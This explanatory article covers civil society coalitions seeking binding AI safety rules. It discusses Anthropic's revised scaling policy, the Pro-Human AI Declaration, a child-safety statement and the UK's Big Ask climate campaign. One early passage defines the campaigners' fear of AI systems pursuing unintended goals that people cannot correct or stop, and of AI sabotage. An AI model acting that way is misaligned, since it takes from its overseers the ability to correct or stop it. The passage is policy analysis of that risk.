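# Broad civil society coalitions campaigning for binding rules on AI safety

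## What a broad coalition for binding rules is

A coalition is a group of separate organisations that keep their own identities and act together on an agreed demand. Unions, churches, charities and professional bodies form coalitions to press for laws and treaties that none of them expects to win alone. Coalitions have campaigned on AI since at least 2013, when non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets autonomously. Groups worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have since formed coalitions too.

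A coalition is broad when its members come from different sectors, constituencies or political camps, regardless of how many members it has. A dozen organizations that include a farmers' union, a diocese and a computer science society can form a broader coalition than two hundred digital rights groups.

### Coalitions and their neighbours

Researchers' definitions of a coalition differ mostly in emphasis. Fox (2010), in *Coalitions and networks*, calls coalitions "partnerships among distinct actors that coordinate action in pursuit of shared goals". Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in their review *Social movement coalitions*, add that the members pool resources. Pooling is a useful test because it separates coalitions from several looser arrangements that newspapers often call coalitions.

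The debate over autonomous weapons contains most of them. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, traces the first efforts at global regulation of military AI to around 2009 and the creation of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. That is a single organisation: it settles its own position and needs nobody else's consent to change it. The open letter on autonomous weapons of July 2015 is a list of signatories. By 2020 some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, according to Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*. Signing took a minute, bound nobody to do anything afterwards and gave no one the authority to negotiate for the rest. (Lists can carry more weight than that. In April 2018 fifty researchers promised to boycott a South Korean university, KAIST, over its suspected weapons work with an arms company, and KAIST soon clarified that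 it would not work on such weapons.)

An informal network is looser still. Its members share interests but do not necessarily act together, according to Commons Library's *Coalition Building Start Here*. AI researchers are an example. Belfield describes them as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and about what policy should achieve. Some advised diplomats and some wrote letters, but no one could commit the network to a position. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could take a position because it had member organisations and one demand.

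A mass movement is larger than a coalition and includes people who belong to no organisation. For example, Win Without War was one coalition within the movement against the Iraq War, which held large protests around the world in February 2003.

Coalitions also differ in how long they last, and some exist only for a single march. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) distinguishes long-standing advocacy coalitions from "coalitions of convenience", short-lived alliances that form around a particular threat or opportunity. It also distinguishes coordination among allies, who share core beliefs about policy, from coordination among rivals, who agree only that a problem needs to be addressed. Broad coalitions usually include both allies and rivals, which makes them harder to run than ordinary coalitions. Members of ordinary coalitions typically hold the same values and disagree mainly about facts,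 according to the foundation's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025).

Campaign for Action (2016) treats a coalition as one choice among several, generally helpful when an organisation lacks the resources or influence to act alone. There is some evidence that movements with broad coalitions do better. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of protests against market reforms in five Latin American countries, where movements were more successful if activists had formed broad coalitions. They also cite a study of campaigns against hospital privatisation in the United States with a similar result. These are small comparisons, and a movement that is already strong may find partners more easily. Both also concern attempts to stop a change, whereas AI safety campaigners mostly want a new law, which is probably harder to achieve.

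### What AI safety campaigners fear and ask for

Campaigners mainly fear misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use capable AI to cause harm, for instance to build a biological weapon they could not have built unaided. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop them. Some developers plan for versions of both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), for example, covers help with chemical and biological weapons as well as sabotage by AI systems that people have come to rely on heavily. The more modest demands are that developers publish safety plans, report incidents and admit independent auditors. Other campaigners want to require a licence before release, or want a moratorium, which is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The most far-reaching demand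 is a ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, though campaigns define it differently.

### Binding and voluntary rules

A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty obligation that someone can enforce. A voluntary rule may be just as detailed, but whoever adopted it can drop it at any time. AI has many voluntary rules. Chesterman calls the international response "overwhelmingly non-binding" and observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

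Campaigners want binding rules because whoever makes a pledge can withdraw it. The standard example is now from February 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its pause commitment.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that later adopted similar frameworks. They also point to an escape clause that many readers missed. In the 2023 text it covered only an extreme emergency, but under the second version Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

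Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its argument is that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its announcement Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

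- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim of low risk without proving high risk.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could probably not meet the highest requirements by itself. RAND, a US research organisation, describes its top security standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

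Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive had told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 kept a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained in April, on its page of policy updates, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though it is not obliged to. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, Anthropic still declines to commit itself unilaterally.

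Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He concedes that outsiders could easily think the company had bound itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He also defends flexibility because a rigid promise made early can force a company into measures that turn out to do little for safety. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer candour to a promise it would not have kept. But they think the old commitment had some value, because breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation and an actual pause would have signalled to the world that the danger was serious.

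Campaigners care more about how Anthropic can change its policy than about why it does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's governance. The company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. No legislature has to approve the changes, and no court can object to them. A law would also have met Anthropic's main complaint, because it would have bound the company's competitors on the same day. Anthropic more or less agrees, and in version 3.0 of the policy it describes third-party governance of all relevant developers as probably the best way to carry out the policy's recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that the company should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

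Making a rule law changes who has to agree before it can be loosened, but legislators can still repeal or weaken it. Voluntary rules are still useful, and a pledge that a company takes seriously may achieve more than a law without an enforcer. Karnofsky recalls that one aim of the company frameworks from the start was to test practices that regulators could later require, and they did help shape the EU AI Act's code of practice and the state laws in California and New York.

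### Technically neutral aims

A technically neutral aim is a demand that states the outcome or duty a binding rule should require, without prescribing a technology or safety method for meeting it. The term has no settled definition in the literature and is easy to confuse with two others.

One technically neutral demand is that, before release, a developer must satisfy an independent examiner that its model will not help a small team build a biological weapon. A demand that the developer filter its model's answers with a classifier is not neutral, because it specifies the tool. A parents' association and a nurses' union can both sign the first demand without an opinion on classifiers, and it will still apply if something better is invented.

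Anthropic moved in the same direction when it rewrote its policy. Earlier versions listed required controls for each safety level, but the company came to find such lists too rigid for future models. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. The company acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Any technically neutral demand has the same weakness if it doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met.

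Technology-neutral regulation is the legal idea that the same rule should apply whatever technology people use. Chesterman gives examples of rules that fall short of it. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and traffic law in many countries makes it an offence to leave a car unattended, so both need amending for autonomous ships and cars. A demand aimed only at frontier AI is not technology-neutral, since it singles out one technology, but it can still be technically neutral about how developers make that technology safe.

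A coalition is politically neutral if it takes no side between political parties, so it can be neutral and still demand a very specific engineering fix.

The closest academic position is probably that of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose 2025 book Chesterman reviews. Maas is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, because techniques either serve both harmless and harmful purposes or do not match identifiable harms, and he proposes focusing on capabilities. A neutrally worded demand can still be strong. For example, a ban on superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe prescribes no safety method.

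### Six questions for judging a coalition

Most campaigns to change policy fail. *A Little Opposition is a Good Thing* (Magee, 2019) reports a study of about a hundred US policy issues in which advocates secured significant change 28 percent of the time. A single defeat is therefore weak evidence of how well a coalition was built, and a single victory is not much better, so examining the coalition's parts is more informative.

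1. **Who belongs?** The number of logos matters less than which sectors and political camps they represent, and who is missing. Membership can also reflect the founders' acquaintance: Van Dyke and Amos cite research that explains who joined Win Without War by past collaborations and the social connections of five activists.

2. **What does it demand?** The wording should show whether the rule would be binding, whom it would cover and who would decide that a developer had complied.

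3. **How does it decide, and who pays?** *Articulation in the Web of Transnational Social Movements* lists four things that the political scientist Sidney Tarrow thinks a lasting coalition needs: a shared way of framing the issue, trust, a means of managing differences, and benefits for everyone who takes part. Money belongs under the same heading, since a coalition with one large funder can lose its income in an afternoon.

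4. **How does it reach lawmakers?** A coalition cannot vote, so it needs a champion, meaning a legislator or government that carries its demand inside the body that decides. Magee's reading of the research is that most change comes when policymakers and outside advocates regard themselves as one team.

5. **Which forum does it use?** The choice settles who can block the demand and how far the resulting rule reaches. A US state can legislate without waiting for Congress, but another country needs its own law. The landmine campaign got its treaty outside the usual UN disarmament forum.

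6. **What opening does it have?** An election can provide one, and so can a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or scare that pushes an issue up the agenda. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. Openings also close. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 led governments on several continents to set up safety institutes. Two years later Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the organisers of the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action".

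## Bringing unlike groups together

A broad coalition can show legislators that a demand has support well beyond the groups that usually make it. But it takes longer to assemble than an alliance of like-minded groups, and it may end up asking for less. Lobbying research suggests that diversity helps most on issues the public is already following. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 attracted an unusually wide range of signatories but required very little of them.

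### What breadth brings and what it costs

Legislators asked to back a bill usually want to know who else supports it and who will be angry if it passes. They could have guessed the views of a single union or church, but they learn more when a teachers' union and an evangelical group ask for the same thing, because the two disagree about much else and don't usually do each other favours.

Unlike groups also know different people. A progressive organisation may have worked with Democratic offices for years without ever meeting a Republican committee chair. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, made a similar argument about the declaration. She told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that her union could press for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, religious organisations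 and allies from the other party joined in.

Groups with different skills can also do work that the others could not easily do. A parents' group can find a mother willing to testify about what a chatbot did to her child, and a research institute can spot a loophole in a draft bill.

The first difficulty in building a broad coalition is bargaining. Every new member has something it cannot sign, and its staff may have to consult a board or a membership before agreeing to a change of wording. These negotiations can take months, while the legislature moves on.

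Free riding is a less visible problem for coalitions. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that people who share an interest often fail to work for it because each benefits whether or not they help. For example, a new AI law would protect children even if their parents' association did nothing to help pass it. Broad coalitions are probably more prone to free riding than narrow ones because AI is the main focus of only a few members and the third or fourth priority of the rest.

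Bargaining can also weaken the demand. Members may remove whatever any of them dislikes until only a platitude is left, or they may include every member's request, so that outsiders cannot tell which matters most.

### What lobbying research has found

Political scientists have tested these ideas mainly on ordinary legislation and regulation. Their results favour diverse coalitions, with one important exception.

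Lorenz (2020), in *Prioritized Interests*, used the positions that interest groups had taken on thousands of bills to study why committees in the US Congress consider some bills but not most. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many different kinds of interest. Neither the number of supporters nor their campaign contributions had the same association. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time, so they treat varied support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages. This finding matters for AI campaigns because they tend to advertise how many signatures they have.

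*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) studies lobbying over the 1996 US welfare reform. Groups that represent poor people have little money and few votes to offer, and Phinney argues that working with unlike partners is one way they can still have influence. The partners bring resources and information, and their presence shows legislators that support is wide. Small AI safety groups face a similar disadvantage against companies that can outspend them many times over.

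In *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change*, Nelson and Yackee (2012) studied federal agencies, which write the detailed rules after a law has passed. They surveyed participants in rulemaking and found that lobbying in coalitions was associated with influence on policy. They argue, in part, that a coalition can give officials new information. An agency has less use for ten members that all submit the same facts.

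*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined lobbying on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of public attention, but on obscure issues diversity didn't help and could be a disadvantage. A plausible reason is that politicians need evidence of wide support when voters are paying attention, but otherwise may care more about technical advice, which a small, united group can supply faster.

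Some AI safety issues, such as chatbots that harm children, are prominent with the public, while others, such as security standards for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), are not. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Junk's result applies to AI safety, a broad coalition should find it easier to win rules on chatbots that harm children than rules on catastrophic risk, unless it can make catastrophic risk as prominent.

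None of these studies is an experiment, since groups choose which causes to join. A mild and popular bill will attract supporters of every kind and would probably have advanced without them, which would make diversity look more effective than it is. Campaigners also recruit unlikely allies when they expect a hard fight, which can make diversity look less effective than it is. Researchers can control for how popular or contested an issue is, but only as well as they can measure it. The data also rarely include coalitions that broke up before taking a public position, which are the ones where diversity did the most harm.

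### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, organised the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced models for at least six months. According to Dawn, more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who later founded his own AI company.

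For the declaration, the institute changed its method and brought people together before asking for signatures. Max Tegmark, one of its founders, invited the participants. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union had talked with him over several months and had found that its own guidelines for AI in schools were close to the institute's thinking. The institute also employs people for this work, including a liaison for American religious groups and an organiser who builds coalitions with labour unions. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, attended a trial meeting in Manhattan before the main one.

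The main meeting took place in a New Orleans hotel, almost certainly from 26 to 28 January. The Future of Life Institute gives those dates in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and on its page for participants, which also lists check-in times. Nguyen, who first reported the story for The Verge, puts the meeting in "early January".

Nguyen reports that about 90 people came and that nobody knew who else had been invited until they entered the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. She describes the attendance list as private, but the Future of Life Institute has a web page naming almost a hundred people, including a dozen of its own staff and six from Worldview Studio, which helped to run the event. The rest include two staff members of the conservative Heritage Foundation, an analyst from the American Civil Liberties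 Union, a rabbi, the head of AI governance at the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and several parents who campaign on online harm. About twenty came from organisations that already worked mainly on AI safety, and people who had never thought about the subject were not in the majority.

The institute left out the AI industry on purpose. Its Asilomar conference in 2017 had produced 23 principles with the support of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk, and some of those people now run the companies the institute wants to restrain. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that corporate views tend to take over any meeting about AI because companies have more influence and money. The institute seems to have meant to exclude the large developers, since the participants' page includes the chief executives of Conjecture, an AI safety startup, and Servitium AI.

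Keeping the companies out probably made agreement easier, and it protected the group from the charge that the industry had written its own rules. But it also narrowed the declaration's support. A business that supports regulation of its own sector is a surprising ally, and legislators who worry about jobs and investment may listen to it sooner than to a charity. The developers' absence also lets opponents describe the project as hostile to the technology. Dawn notes that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

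Accounts differ on how much the participants wrote. In the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) says that the text came out of several workshops and that the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. Weingarten helped draft it although she could not attend. Richardson describes the meeting in *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, a religious body that later signed. She writes that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the institute, opened by warning of a "race to replace" human beings. Participants then discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom and privacy, and at the end someone introduced the declaration. Aguirre's phrase appears in the declaration's preamble, which the institute alone wrote and signed.

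Separating the preamble from the principles was sensible because an organisation can sign the principles without adopting the preamble. The preamble contains the most contentious language, including an attack on an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity.

According to Nguyen, 94 percent of those present approved even the least popular position. That is a high figure for a group that included Heritage researchers and the head of Progressive Democrats of America. But the institute had chosen the guests, and people who disliked its aims had little reason to travel to New Orleans.

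### What the declaration asks for

The final text has 33 principles under five headings. Dawn and some other accounts report 34, probably because the draft on the participants' page lists the principle on honesty about a system's capabilities twice.

It is easy to find something for each constituency:

- For unions, decisions about AI's role in transforming work need democratic support, and people should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates.
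- For parents, companies may not exploit children through emotional attachment, and chatbots must pass tests for harms such as increased suicidal thinking before release.
- For religious and conservative groups, AI should not supplant family or faith communities, must not curtail religious practice and may never have legal personhood.
- For AI safety groups, nobody may develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control need independent review before anyone develops them.

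Strong demands remained in the declaration after the bargaining, including the ban on superintelligence and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Both would need binding rules. But the bargaining also made the declaration long, and some of its principles could not be enforced by any legislature as written, such as the one that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems". The declaration does not rank its 33 principles or indicate which ones its supporters would push for first. Several of its best-known endorsers had earlier signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which made a single demand.

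One point of agreement seems to have narrowed. Allen told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the principles mention only weapons of mass destruction.

Signatories do not have to accept every line of the principles, only to "agree with the spirit" of them, as the text puts it. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, noted when signing that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy. Other signatories may have had similar unstated doubts, since a liability policy would have to turn a general principle into a rule about who pays.

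### Who signed, and how many

The institute published the declaration on 4 March 2026. More than 40 organisations supported it at launch, according to InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. They included:

- the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union
- the Congress of Christian Leaders
- the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank
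- Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen, a consumer group.

The individual signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nguyen called it the broadest range of signatories she had seen on a single political document.

The total then grew quickly and became less informative. By September the declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed about 310 organisations. More than a dozen entries are duplicates, and others include a travel blog, a sports photography site, a Norwegian secondary school, several private individuals and an entry that reads "Self". Lorenz's evidence suggests that a committee chair should care about the core of a few dozen organisations rather than the full list, which includes everyone who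 filled in a form.

Even in the core, some names represent less support than they appear to. The Verge, relying on information from the institute, first reported that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had signed. It later corrected the signatory to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The difference matters to a legislator who wants to know whether the unions will campaign on the issue. The president of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the declaration, but the association is not among the listed organisations. Heritage and the American Civil Liberties Union sent people to New Orleans but are not listed either. A leader who signs personally can speak for the cause but cannot promise the help of the organisation's staff, and colleagues may not know about the signature.

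### The poll and the advertising

Before the launch, the institute tested the principles in a poll with the firm Tavern Research. They surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports the results.

Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In one, AI serves people, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies are accountable for the harm they cause. In the other, progress is fast, the government avoids heavy rules, and markets determine what works. Eighty percent chose the first and 10 percent the second. Among Donald Trump's 2024 voters, 73 percent chose the first, compared with 89 percent of Kamala Harris's. Sixty-nine percent supported prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, and 9 percent were opposed.

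The partisan comparison is the most useful part, because it supports the idea that a cross-party coalition reflects a cross-party public. The levels deserve more caution. The institute commissioned the questions and had an interest in the answers. The first vision packs several popular protections into one option and mentions no cost, such as a delayed medical treatment or a Chinese lead. People who agree that superintelligence should be prohibited may not care enough to change their vote, and the Seismic Foundation's ranking suggests that many do not. (The reporting was also a little careless. The press release gives 83 percent as the figure for the most popular principle, while the poll's own report has 85 percent for the principle that humans should be able to override AI systems.)

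Javorsky defended the poll as a check on the meeting, since civil society leaders gathered together can easily think they are representative when they aren't. That is a good reason to run a poll, but an independent pollster who gave respondents the opponents' best arguments would have provided a stronger check.

The institute had also begun an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, and planned to spend up to $8 million on it. According to Hardin, the campaign was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina in March. It gives the declaration a reach that few of the smaller signatories could have afforded, but the money came from the organiser. As a charity, the institute can raise the issue before an election but cannot support candidates.

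Ekō, an online campaigning group that claims 23 million members, sent its executive director to New Orleans and later started its own petition, Ekō's *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), with a target of one million names. The petition is much more partisan than the coalition's declaration. In it, Ekō accuses "tech billionaires" of infiltrating government and names Musk and Altman. On the conservative side, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies used the press release to accuse Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Members of a broad coalition can present the same text differently to different audiences, but they risk trouble when one audience reads what the other was told.

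### Two other ways to organise

Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced a more permanent body with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, on 15 September. Its members come from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. It has five workstreams: coordinating policy, designing a "pro-human" set of AI technologies, working with countries other than the United States and China, developing campaign messages and shaping markets.

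The coalition differs from the declaration in almost every respect. It has a chief executive and an executive director, so someone is responsible for keeping members working together. Its members include think tanks such as the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital as well as AI policy groups. Only the first workstream is directly about law, and the coalition's general aim of AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair" is too vague for a legislator to know what to vote for. The coalition may become an effective place to coordinate campaigns for binding rules, but at its launch it was not yet campaigning for any particular rule.

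The steering committee has five members: Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec), the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic funder), Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Having funders on the committee gives a coalition a better chance of paying its staff next year. But it also makes it harder for members that depend on grants to oppose the committee's choices, and a coalition of unlike groups needs members who are willing to oppose them.

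The child safety statement of July 2026 is simpler. 5Rights Foundation, a charity that works on children's rights online, coordinated it before the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and signatories included Save the Children and Amnesty International. It asked governments for ten measures, including the technically neutral aim of precertification, which would require a company to show that a system affecting children is safe before it goes on sale.

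The numbers vary here too. The title of the 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* mentions only organisations, but the text refers to "more than 100 organisations and experts". Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) gives a figure of more than 50 organisations and experts. More people may have signed between the two announcements. Neither announcement counts organisations and individual experts separately, so neither gives the size of the coalition.

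5Rights helped its members agree by presenting the ten measures as ways to keep promises that governments had already made, above all in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A children's charity can sign such a statement without adopting a new position on AI. The statement has supporters on every continent, but they appear to be less politically diverse than the members of the declaration, who had to agree despite much larger differences.

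### Names, staff, money and votes

A signature costs almost nothing, so it is worth asking what else the members of each alliance have promised.

| | What members visibly provide | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | A name and agreement with "the spirit" of the text; a few add their own campaigning | Future of Life Institute, which wrote the preamble, ran the poll and pays for the advertising |
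| Pro-Human AI Coalition | Membership; the five steering organisations also help to direct it | Its own executives and steering committee |
| 5Rights statement | A name on ten measures | 5Rights Foundation, as coordinator |

Votes are the rarest contribution that groups make. Participants in New Orleans could vote on the principles, but the hundreds of organisations that signed later could only accept or reject the finished text. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's description of its work does not say whether ordinary members vote on its positions. Unions and churches could also influence how their members vote in elections by telling them how legislators have acted on AI. The declaration does not ask them to do this, nor does it commit signatories to withdraw endorsements, even from legislators who ignore all 33 principles.

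This arrangement suits a first step, and Weingarten described a statement of principles as the place to start. An organisation that signs one may later contribute staff time. Project Liberty is the clearest example so far. Its institute signed the declaration with a reservation about liability. Six months later, its founder and two of its senior people were among the five co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, and two of those three became the coalition's full-time leaders.

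## Agreeing on one demand

The groups in a broad coalition agree more readily on a loosely worded demand, because each can read its own aims into it. But lawyers eventually have to turn the demand into a statute that specifies who must do what, by when, and who decides whether they have done it. Almost every group would sign a call for "safe AI", but legislators could not vote on something so vague. If the coalition instead proposed a full draft bill, which could go straight to a committee, many members would want changes before signing.

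A technically neutral demand, which names a result but not a method, is easier to sign because groups that disagree about methods need only agree on the result. It can also lead to a worse law, since if nobody can measure the result, leaving out the method may remove the only exact part of the demand. The disagreement over methods also remains, and may resurface after the law has passed, when the coalition has lost interest.

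Social Change Lab surveyed more than 100 political scientists and sociologists about what makes social movements succeed. The respondents ranked achievable demands second among strategic and tactical factors, and rated a clear political goal among the most important organisational factors. These are opinions rather than measurements, and it is easier to judge whether a demand was achievable after a movement has won it. A coalition that wants a binding rule has to ask for one, although Occupy Wall Street changed how Americans talk about inequality while refusing to make specific demands.

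### The Big Ask

The Big Ask was a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a British climate law. Its demand was exact but left the methods open. Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* is the fullest account and draws on interviews with campaigners, politicians and officials. Childs was on the campaign team, so it is partly a participant's account.

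The idea came from a conversation on an office staircase in late 2004. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner, had noticed that British emissions had stopped falling while ministers kept publishing strategies to reduce them. She partly blamed the form of the government's target, a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide by 2010. A target for a single year doesn't limit emissions in the years before it. Suppose a country that emits 100 units a year promises to emit 80 in year ten. If it cuts two units every year, it emits 890 units over the decade. If it does nothing for nine years and then drops to 80, it keeps the same promise but emits 980. Worthington wanted to limit total emissions with five-year carbon budgets, modelled on the Kyoto Protocol.

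Friends of the Earth turned this into a short demand for a law requiring the UK to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3 percent every year. Martyn Williams, its parliamentary campaigner, wrote a two-page draft bill that required annual reports to Parliament and cut ministers' pay if they repeatedly failed. The campaigners deliberately did not say how the UK should reduce its emissions. For example, they did not reject nuclear power, because an argument about it might have distracted people from the bill.

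No coalition negotiated this text. In February 2005 Friends of the Earth offered the idea to other environmental groups, with little success. WWF and the RSPB, a bird charity, preferred to wait and see, and Greenpeace rejected it, although it later changed its mind. Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns to focus on this one. In April three MPs, one from each main party, introduced the draft bill in Parliament. The public campaign began on 25 May 2005, soon after a general election, with the help of Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer.

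The campaign gained allies once it had a definite proposal. In July WWF, Christian Aid and Help the Aged helped publicise the proposed law. Later that month energy companies joined environmental groups in asking the prime minister for annual targets, which they said would give businesses the certainty to invest in low-carbon technology. The companies would probably have been much less keen on a bill that required particular technologies.

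In September more than 100 groups launched Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition of environmental, development, faith and women's organisations and trade unions. In an online comparison of British campaigns, lgonza and a co-author say the Big Ask built the coalition. Carter and Childs describe a more distant relationship, in which Friends of the Earth guarded what it saw as its own idea and the coalition's members disagreed about whether to support it. Friends of the Earth and the coalition worked together more closely after a year or so, and in November 2006 more than 25,000 people attended a Stop Climate Chaos rally in London.

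The main tactic was to have voters write to their own MPs and ask them to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, calling for the law. Campaigners found that an MP would usually sign after receiving about 200 postcards, so local groups tried to reach that number in as many constituencies as possible. By November 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed, including a majority in every party. The total was the fifth-highest for any such motion since 1939, though signing commits an MP to very little. The government announced a climate bill on 15 November. People kept writing while Parliament considered it, and Friends of the Earth says nearly 200,000 people contacted their MPs in all.

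### What Parliament enacted

The campaigners asked the government to strengthen its draft bill of March 2007 by requiring an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 instead of 60 percent, including aviation and shipping, and setting annual targets. In June 2008 more than 80 Labour MPs backed the first two changes. The new Committee on Climate Change, an independent advisory body, then recommended them, and ministers accepted them that October. On 28 October 2008 MPs passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3.

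Ministers never accepted binding annual targets. David Miliband, the environment secretary when the government announced the bill, called them "silly", because a cold winter could push up fuel use and put the government in breach. The Act instead has five-year carbon budgets, and the government promised only an indicative range for each year within them. Friends of the Earth objected that a budget can outlast a government, so ministers who miss one can blame their predecessors.

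| | What the Big Ask first demanded | What the Act required in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A cut of at least 3 percent every year | Five-year carbon budgets |
| Long-term target | None stated; 3 percent a year from 2005 compounds to about 75 percent by 2050 | A cut of at least 80 percent by 2050 |
| Scrutiny | Annual reports to Parliament | Regular reports to Parliament and an independent committee |
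| Energy technologies | Left open | Left open |

The campaigners lost less than the dispute suggested. Five-year budgets had been Worthington's idea, and she proposed them because they limit the total amount of carbon. By then she was helping to draft the bill inside government, and she thought her former colleagues' insistence on annual targets was a distraction.

The Act could leave the choice of technology open because a tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same whether it comes from a power station or a lorry. Ministers can build nuclear plants or wind farms, or subsidise insulation, and officials can add up the resulting emissions. A new government can favour different technologies without repealing the law.

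Leaving methods open makes it harder to hold ministers to account before the target date, because they can publish a vague plan and say that a target decades away is still within reach. The Grantham Research Institute's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act* (2018) found a related weakness and recommended giving the government a statutory deadline for publishing its carbon plans.

Courts have filled part of the gap. In July 2022 the High Court ruled in favour of Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project that the government's Net Zero Strategy was unlawful because it lacked sufficient detail on how ministers would meet their targets, according to Friends of the Earth's *How the Climate Change Act helped us hold the government to account*. Friends of the Earth's *High Court judgment on government's climate plan* reports that the three groups won again against the replacement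 plan less than two years later. Lord Deben, who as John Gummer had been one of the three MPs who introduced the original draft bill, gave evidence for them. These accounts come from the winning side, but they illustrate how a court can enforce an outcome without choosing the means. The judges decided whether the plan explained how the country would reach the target, not which power stations ministers should build.

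### How much the campaign caused

When the bill passed, Yorke said the law had come about "simply because hundreds of thousands of people on the ground hassled their MP", according to Friends of the Earth Europe. An interview published by the Energy Institute lists at least four reasons for the overwhelming vote, starting with civil society.

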